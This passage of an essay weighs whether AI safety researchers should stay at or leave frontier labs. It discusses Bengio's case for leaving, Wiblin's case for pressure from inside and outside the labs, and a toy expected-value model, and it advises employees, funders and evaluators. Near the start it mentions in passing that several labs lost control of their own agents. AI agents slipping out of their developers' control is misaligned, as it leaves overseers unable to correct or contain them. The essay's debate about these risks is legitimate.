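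The July letter had more signatories than OpenAI had employees in 2023. They were spread across several companies, and many had a lot of money at stake. But if even a few hundred had said what their employer would have to do to make them leave, they would have had much more leverage than a request to the government gave them.

### Bengio's case for leaving

In October 2026 Bengio asked safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier companies. His premise is that no company or country is prepared to build AI safely. This is easy to accept after a summer in which several labs lost control of their own agents.

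He then argues that the companies won't stop themselves. Altman and Amodei gave the UN Security Council speeches much like his own, but he thinks they act as if they have no choice. Shareholders, profit and the race keep them from stopping. He rejects their two main excuses, that China must not get there first and that each company is the only one that would use the technology morally. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. This may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic has delayed a model and the next Congress looks friendlier to regulation, though neither has stopped the race.

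Bengio writes that the efforts of safety staff don't slow the race enough, partly because safety sometimes conflicts with getting the next model out. In CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he said that even people working on safety at the companies "in some ways, are contributing to this". Even if both statements are true, it doesn't follow that a particular researcher should leave. If a lab's safety staff together lower the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 11%, the lab is still unsafe, but the world is better off. To show that they should leave, Bengio also needs the claim that their work does more harm by speeding up or excusing the race than good by reducing the danger. That is plausible for someone whose research mainly makes a product easier to sell, but much less so for someone who tests whether a model is hiding its reasoning.

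Finally, Bengio says researchers who leave have somewhere better to go. LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it. He is openly recruiting as well as arguing. His offer addresses the common complaint that those who leave have nowhere useful to work, but LawZero can't employ everyone, and its research may not succeed in time.

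The best argument for staying is that some work requires access to the most capable models, many of which the labs have not released. Bengio concedes part of this. Insiders also make outsiders more effective. METR relied on Korbak, and Coxon's warning was more convincing because Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, supported it. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. If the danger is as close as some forecasters now think, there may also be little time to build anything outside the labs.

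These reasons justify staying to speak up much better than they justify staying quiet. Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at Anthropic, in which people just focus on making their own work as safe as they can. Someone who does this gives up most of the influence that was supposed to justify staying. She may also, as Hirschman warned, see every new danger as another reason not to leave.

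Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues for pressure from both inside and outside AI companies. He wants staff to object loudly and sometimes quit, while journalists find out what companies are doing and experts explain why it is wrong. He thinks such pressure has achieved a lot with modest effort and can work faster than legislation. For example, outside critics got Anthropic to promise to revise its draft federal bill, but Wiblin thinks the promised changes are too small, so he asked Anthropic's staff to keep pressing. His approach is more convincing than telling everyone to leave or everyone to stay, because insiders and outsiders can each do things the other group can't, although anyone can claim to be needed inside.

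### Deciding from here

Leaving a lab or arguing with it can't undo past acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's A is 2, with half of it already in the past, B is 3 without the pause commitment, and D is 1. Counting only future effects, the lab is worth supporting if q is above 0.5. If pressure from staff and evaluators raised q from 0.45 to 0.55, the remaining value would rise from −0.2 to +0.2. The value of the whole project, including past acceleration, would still be −0.8. A supporter could reasonably stay because the remaining value is positive and still think that founding the lab was harmful.

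Funders should pay in instalments and decide on each one by the value that remains. If that value is negative, they should stop and publish the reason. If it is positive and the lab still needs the money, they should ask for something enforceable in return, such as a consent right or a fixed amount of computing power for safety research. If the lab wouldn't miss the money, their exit can have an effect only through the reason they publish.

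Employees have to compare staying with the best way of leaving. In the earlier example, the value of a well-known researcher working at OpenAI in 2025 was −0.55. If her public resignation would raise q by 0.1 percentage points, leaving is worth +0.7 in the same units. To do as well by staying, she would have to raise q by about 0.23 points, more than four times what the example assumed. If she would instead leave silently for a job unrelated to AI, she would only have to raise q by 0.13 points for staying to be as good.

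A safety-motivated employee can't measure how much good she does by staying at a lab that has drifted, but she can ask whether she has changed an important decision in the past six months, or done safety work that she couldn't have done elsewhere. If she has done neither, she should leave. If she stays, she should write down what would make her leave and agree on it with colleagues, so that they can threaten to leave together before the lab acts. When she does leave, she should say why, and she should join another frontier lab only if it passes the same test.

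Outside allies should keep working with a lab as long as they can examine its models before it makes its main decisions and can publish their findings. They should praise particular acts rather than the company, because a lab can keep using a general endorsement long after it has stopped deserving it. If a lab's redactions would hide information that would change how dangerous readers think its models are, the evaluators should say they can no longer vouch for the report, and withdraw if the lab doesn't back down.
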